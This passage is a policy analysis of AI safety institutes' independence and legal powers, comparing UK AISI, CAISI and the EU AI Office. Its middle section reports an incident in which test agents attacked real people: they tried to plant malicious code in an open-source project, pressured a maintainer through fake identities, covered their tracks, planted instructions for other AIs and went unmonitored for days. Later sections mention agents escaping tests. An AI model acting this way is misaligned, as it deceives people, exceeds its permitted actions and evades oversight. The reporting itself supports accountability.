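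Whether private or public reporting works better depends largely on what the company intends to do. If it wants to fix the flaw, a private report works nearly as well as a public one and keeps criminals from learning the attack. If it would rather ignore the flaw, confidentiality hides the problem from people who might change its mind. An institute often can't tell what the company intends until after it has reported the flaw.

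Before testing starts, the institute and the company should agree on what the institute will publish. If the institute decides afterwards, it has to choose each time between its relationship with the company and the public's interest, and every critical report looks hostile. If both sides expect a summary after a certain period, the company can plan for it, and publication doesn't depend on the staff's courage.

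This would only partly solve the wider problem of independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers they have selected. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since developers don't pay UK AISI or CAISI. But developers still have some of the same influence over these institutes, because they decide whether to give them access.

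### Whether either institute has softened a finding

There is no public evidence that UK AISI or CAISI has softened a finding to please a company or a government. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the technology industry, but the story included no example.

This is weak reassurance, because softening would happen in private. A tester might replace "easily" with "sometimes" in a draft, or a manager might decide that a result needs another month of work. Outsiders would see only the final version, and both the institute and the company would have reasons to keep quiet.

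The clearest case of suppressed findings is the government's halt to CAISI's reports. It shows that dependence on a government can silence an institute more completely than dependence on a company is known to have done. For example, the public learned of CAISI's reported praise for Fable 5's original safeguards from Anthropic rather than from CAISI. The government stopped whole reports, so the case doesn't show that staff changed their findings.

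CAISI's harshest public report on a named developer concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models it could download without needing the company's permission. One would expect this if relying on American companies for access made testers cautious about criticising them. But examining foreign models is one of the centre's official duties, and DeepSeek's safeguards did perform much worse in its tests.

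Two of UK AISI's choices could also look like caution, but neither is good evidence of pressure. It published results on 22 models without naming them, but naming a model with weak safeguards could help attackers choose one. Its fuller account of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks came out 25 days after the launch, but the institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model.

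The timing of the Astra results counts in UK AISI's favour. The institute published these unflattering results on 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House's request, while its access to American models was in doubt.

UK AISI seems willing to criticise models by name. It is much more reserved about companies' decisions, and it did not publicly say whether OpenAI should have released GPT-5.6. Its mandate excludes release decisions, so it doesn't have to make the criticism that companies would resent most, and nobody knows whether it could do so and keep its access.

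### When UK AISI's own tests went wrong

In July 2026 UK AISI had to report that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had spent days acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what the agents did and which of the institute's decisions made the failure possible.

The institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, to compare the networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took actions that went beyond the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

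In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people harmful files and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

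The maintainer refused the code, and the institute's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted. The institute admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, because vigilant people stopped the agents where no technical barrier would have.

UK AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when a test machine sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so the behaviour went unnoticed until general security monitoring caught it.

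The institute was fairly frank about its part in this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The institute could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

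Before publishing, UK AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and continued investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute then announced several changes to its tests. Staff now have to justify giving an evaluation internet access, and the institute is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that a task can be solved as intended. It is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

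This disclosure makes UK AISI more credible in some ways. The institute asks companies to be open about failures, and here it published one that made its own precautions look poor. It also named the models and gave the count for each, although it depends on both developers for access. The institute missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, but the White House's request is enough to explain that.

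The institute may have had little choice about disclosing the incident. The agents had left traces on a public website, strangers were already suspicious of the code, and the institute would have had to tell GitHub. Parts of the report also present its authors' work too favourably. The report calls the behaviour "precisely the kind" that the institute exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation, but the evaluation was not under control, because its agents were pressing a stranger to approve malicious code.

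The changes should also meet the standard that applies to a company's repairs. UK AISI has said what it is changing, which counts as "change made" on the ladder of influence, but an outsider would need to check the new controls before they could count as a verified fix. The institute said it intended to have METR, the private testing group, carry out an independent review, but the two were still working out what it would cover. If METR can examine the new controls and publish its criticisms freely, UK AISI will have accepted the kind of scrutiny that it can request from developers but not require.

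## What legal powers would change

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can demand information and access without the developer's consent. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

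### What each body may do

The table covers legal powers, so "no" means that a developer could lawfully refuse.

| Body | Demand access to a model | Require an answer | Publish findings | Restrict a model | Refer a case to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No | Yes | No | Britain has no single AI regulator |
| CAISI | No | No | Officials paused its reports on models in June 2026 | No | Can advise the Commerce Department, which controls exports |
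| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Within confidentiality rules | Yes, through the Commission | Is itself the regulator |
| South Korea's institute | No | No | Yes | No | Can inform the science ministry, which can investigate |
| Japan's institute | No | No | Yes | No | Can inform ministries, which can only advise |
| Singapore's institute | No | No | Yes | No | Singapore has no general AI regulator |

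No law gives UK AISI or CAISI powers over developers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives testing and enforcement to different bodies. The science minister can run a safety institute that does research and evaluation, but only the minister can investigate companies and order corrections. The act as passed capped fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large developer.

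Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls on companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties for those that don't. Singapore's institute is based at a university and has no general AI law to enforce. The AI Office is therefore the only body in the table that can be used to judge what binding powers add.

### The EU's powers

The AI Act sets out what the Commission can do about a general-purpose model:

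1. Under Article 91, it can ask the developer for documents and information. A developer that refuses, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access for this purpose, including to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
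4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has so far used only the first of these powers. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

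Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient.

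On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not confirmed the plan to investigate.

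### Whether the Act covers escaped agents

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission can't act on these incidents. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission. The agents acted on real systems, but the companies had not meant them to, and the drafters probably had planned trials in mind. A court may eventually have to decide whether the exception applies.

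If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest before release, when testing is most useful. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, even though it has no legal powers.

It is too early to say whether the EU's powers make models safer. The Commission has had them for only four months and has not announced a fine, a restriction or the result of a compulsory evaluation. Both companies answered the formal requests after their voluntary documents fell short, which is weak evidence that compulsion helps. But the replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies disclosed anything they would not have given to a persistent official with no legal powers.

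OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, which the Commission had not discovered itself. If both companies receive large fines, other developers may disclose less, although the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The number and detail of incident reports in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of what legal powers change than the size of any fine.

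### Britain's long-promised law

For years, British ministers have discussed putting UK AISI on a "statutory footing". This could mean writing the institute's existence and duties into law, which would make it harder for a minister to close or redirect it. It could also mean giving the institute powers over companies, but Parliament could do the first without the second.

The government originally promised only the first. In its reply to an earlier committee of MPs, it said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised binding rules for developers and said it would soon consult on them. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had also spoken of making companies' voluntary codes statutory and requiring the companies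 to release safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was still promising a consultation "in due course". When an MP asked her that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the UK government answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

The escape of AI agents in summer 2026 revived the question of whether to legislate. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. In September he wrote to Liam Byrne, a committee chairman, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not say which he preferred. In his October speech he said, "We will legislate wherever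 necessary."

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed case for a law, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls UK AISI's work "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require evidence of safety before release, make companies report incidents, and restrict or halt a model. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

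Twelve days later Burnham adopted some of the committee's language but none of the powers it proposed. He listed independent checks on developers among four principles for an international agreement, and told MPs that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he is "offering" companies the institute's expertise, which they can presumably decline. It also announces a new cabinet committee on AI and points to another £500 million in the Budget for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services.

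The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and others to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Narayan planned amendments on reporting AI-related breaches. These duties would fall mainly on organisations that an AI might attack, and would not help UK AISI get a model from OpenAI.

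### Bills in Congress

The American proposal that has advanced furthest is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, Roll Call reported, but Congress has not passed it. A legal basis would make it harder for officials to rename the centre or change its duties without asking Congress, but it wouldn't by itself let the centre test a model without the developer's consent.

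Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan also released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. The 269-page text would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would also have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws aimed at AI model development for three years, which would probably suspend at least part of California's SB 53.

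House Democrats were among those who opposed the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Four months later, Congress still had not agreed on a plan. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles on 7 October, which included a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

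Audits twice a year might work better for checking a company's security procedures than for checking its models. An auditor who came in June and December 2026 would have missed the launches of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors could confirm a repair before release only if the law tied at least some testing to the release of new models.

### Independent assessors for the White House framework

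Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both help set the secret threshold for a dangerous model and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to assess models. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

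These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in cybersecurity. They don't take money from AI developers, because their contracts restrict outside work. According to the proposal, another assessor would add a manageable amount of time and cost. The added time could still be a problem under the order's 30-day limit.

The centres would be less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already funds their work. The assessors might catch a technical error by the NSA, but would have less reason to say publicly that the NSA had ignored them. A requirement to publish even a short summary of disagreements would help.

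So far the idea is only a think tank's proposal. The administration has kept its testing framework secret, so outsiders can't check whether it already uses such assessors.

### A duty to respond

A duty to respond would demand less of companies than any power to restrict models would. A developer could still reject the advice, but it would have to answer each serious finding by a deadline, stating what it had changed or why it had changed nothing.

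Neither Britain nor the United States imposes such a duty on AI developers, and Byrne's committee did not include it in its list of ten gaps. British ministers have a similar duty to answer parliamentary committees within two months. The EU comes closer because developers must answer the Commission's questions, though answering a question about a model is different from responding to a finding that something is wrong with it.

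In other fields, a duty to respond to advice seems to produce replies more often than changes. Such a duty might be more useful in AI because so few records exist. If OpenAI had been required to answer UK AISI's forecast that testers would find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, it would have had to explain in writing why it considered the model ready, and readers could later have compared that explanation with what happened. The response would have to be due before the launch, since a two-month deadline is longer than the gap between some of OpenAI's releases.

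In 2024, MPs suggested an even lighter measure that needs no legislation. They wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. But this would have worked badly in September 2026, because ministers would have had to name Anthropic for doing what the White House asked.

### The case for powers

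Supporters of stronger powers mainly want reliable access. UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, and ministers had to lobby Washington to get its access restored. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so another government's preference would no longer be enough reason for a developer to refuse.

Legal powers could also produce more verified fixes. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. If the law had required a successful retest before release, OpenAI would have had to fix the configuration first. This is a good argument for a narrow power that lets the company choose the fix and only requires proof that it works.

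Some supporters want the institute itself to be able to stop a launch. During a debate about Fable 5, a member of the House of Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around the model's safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released it anyway. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's account, since the company said only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The peer asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent such launches. The campaign group ControlAI goes further and wants the institute to become an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards.

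Fable 5 is an awkward example for them, however, because CAISI reportedly thought highly of its original safeguards. Since testers can usually find some jailbreak, a law would have to define how much risk is too much. Britain has not done so, and Byrne's committee put this at the top of its list of gaps.

### The case against

Opponents worry that companies would become defensive. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers unprotected models, design documents and lists of known weaknesses. A company's lawyers might forbid this if the testers could use the material to fine the company. Early European experience is consistent with that worry, since the AI Office found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. But the AI Office was asking about hacks that had harmed outsiders, and companies might have been just as guarded with UK AISI on that subject.

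Legal procedures are also slow. In December, the Commission was still assessing replies about incidents from the summer, while OpenAI had repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day. Investigating whether a company broke the law takes longer than fixing a bug, but an institute with both jobs might treat every bug report like a legal case, sending drafts to lawyers and giving the company time to object.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain needs more regulatory capacity, but wants UK AISI to remain independent and non-regulatory. A research body needs to change its tests often, while a regulator has to treat companies consistently and defend its decisions in court. Regulating this way would be difficult today because institutes in different countries use different methods. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about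 inconsistency between the British and American tests. A company that failed one government's test and passed another's would have obvious grounds for appeal.

The most serious objection for Britain may be that its legal powers would not reach far enough. Byrne's committee notes that most of the leading models are built by American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Britain could fine their local offices or ban sales, but a company might respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. British customers would lose the product, and UK AISI would lose its early access. A British ban would also do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download. The EU can be stricter because its market is much larger.

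A law might not have prevented the September hold either. If Britain had required access while the White House asked for delay, Anthropic could not have satisfied both. It had already lost two models to American export controls that summer, so it might well have accepted a British fine.

### Evidence from bodies that gained powers

The best evidence would come from a testing body that gained or lost legal powers while its work stayed similar. The AI Office is the only such case in AI, and it has barely started.

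In his October speech, Narayan used the history of British mill inspection to argue that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. Early laws to protect children in mills "achieved little", he said, because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history supports the case for legal powers at least as well, because the 1833 Factory Act gave those inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. UK AISI has far more experts than the first inspectorate had, but it has no right of entry.

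A recent change in English healthcare is closer to what UK AISI might need. The Health and Care Act 2022 turned the team that investigates safety problems in hospitals into an independent body with power to enter premises and demand documents. It still can't order a hospital to change anything. The Act also restricts disclosure of what staff tell investigators. Parliament evidently thought that people would still speak openly to investigators with compulsory powers if those investigators couldn't punish anyone and kept most of the evidence confidential. The new body began work in October 2023, and comparing how often hospitals followed investigators' advice before and after that date would provide useful evidence for AI.

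### An adviser and a separate regulator

The healthcare example suggests that Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test models without giving it any say over their release. A separate regulator, or a minister, could then act on its findings. This fits the view of Byrne's committee that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament.

An example with Larkfield, the invented developer, shows how this could work. The institute finds a universal jailbreak in Larkfield's new model and reports it privately, as now. If Larkfield fixes the flaw and the institute confirms the fix, the regulator sees the case only as part of an annual total. If Larkfield refuses to fix it, or launches before the retest, the institute sends the finding to the regulator, which can ask for an explanation and delay the model if the explanation is poor.

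Engineers could keep talking to testers, because most findings would stay between them. Larkfield's managers would also know that ignoring a serious finding could lead to an order, a risk that voluntary testing in Britain has never carried. The company might still share less than it does now, since it couldn't be sure which findings the institute would refer. A published threshold for referral would reduce that uncertainty and protect the institute's staff from pressure to let a friendly company off.

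The arrangement also depends on a regulator that is able and willing to act. In 20 years, American workplace regulators have not adopted the CSB's advice on combustible dust, although they had the power to do so. Britain would first have to decide who the regulator is. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. The Tony Blair Institute says that existing regulators need much more money, expertise and power to do the work they already have.
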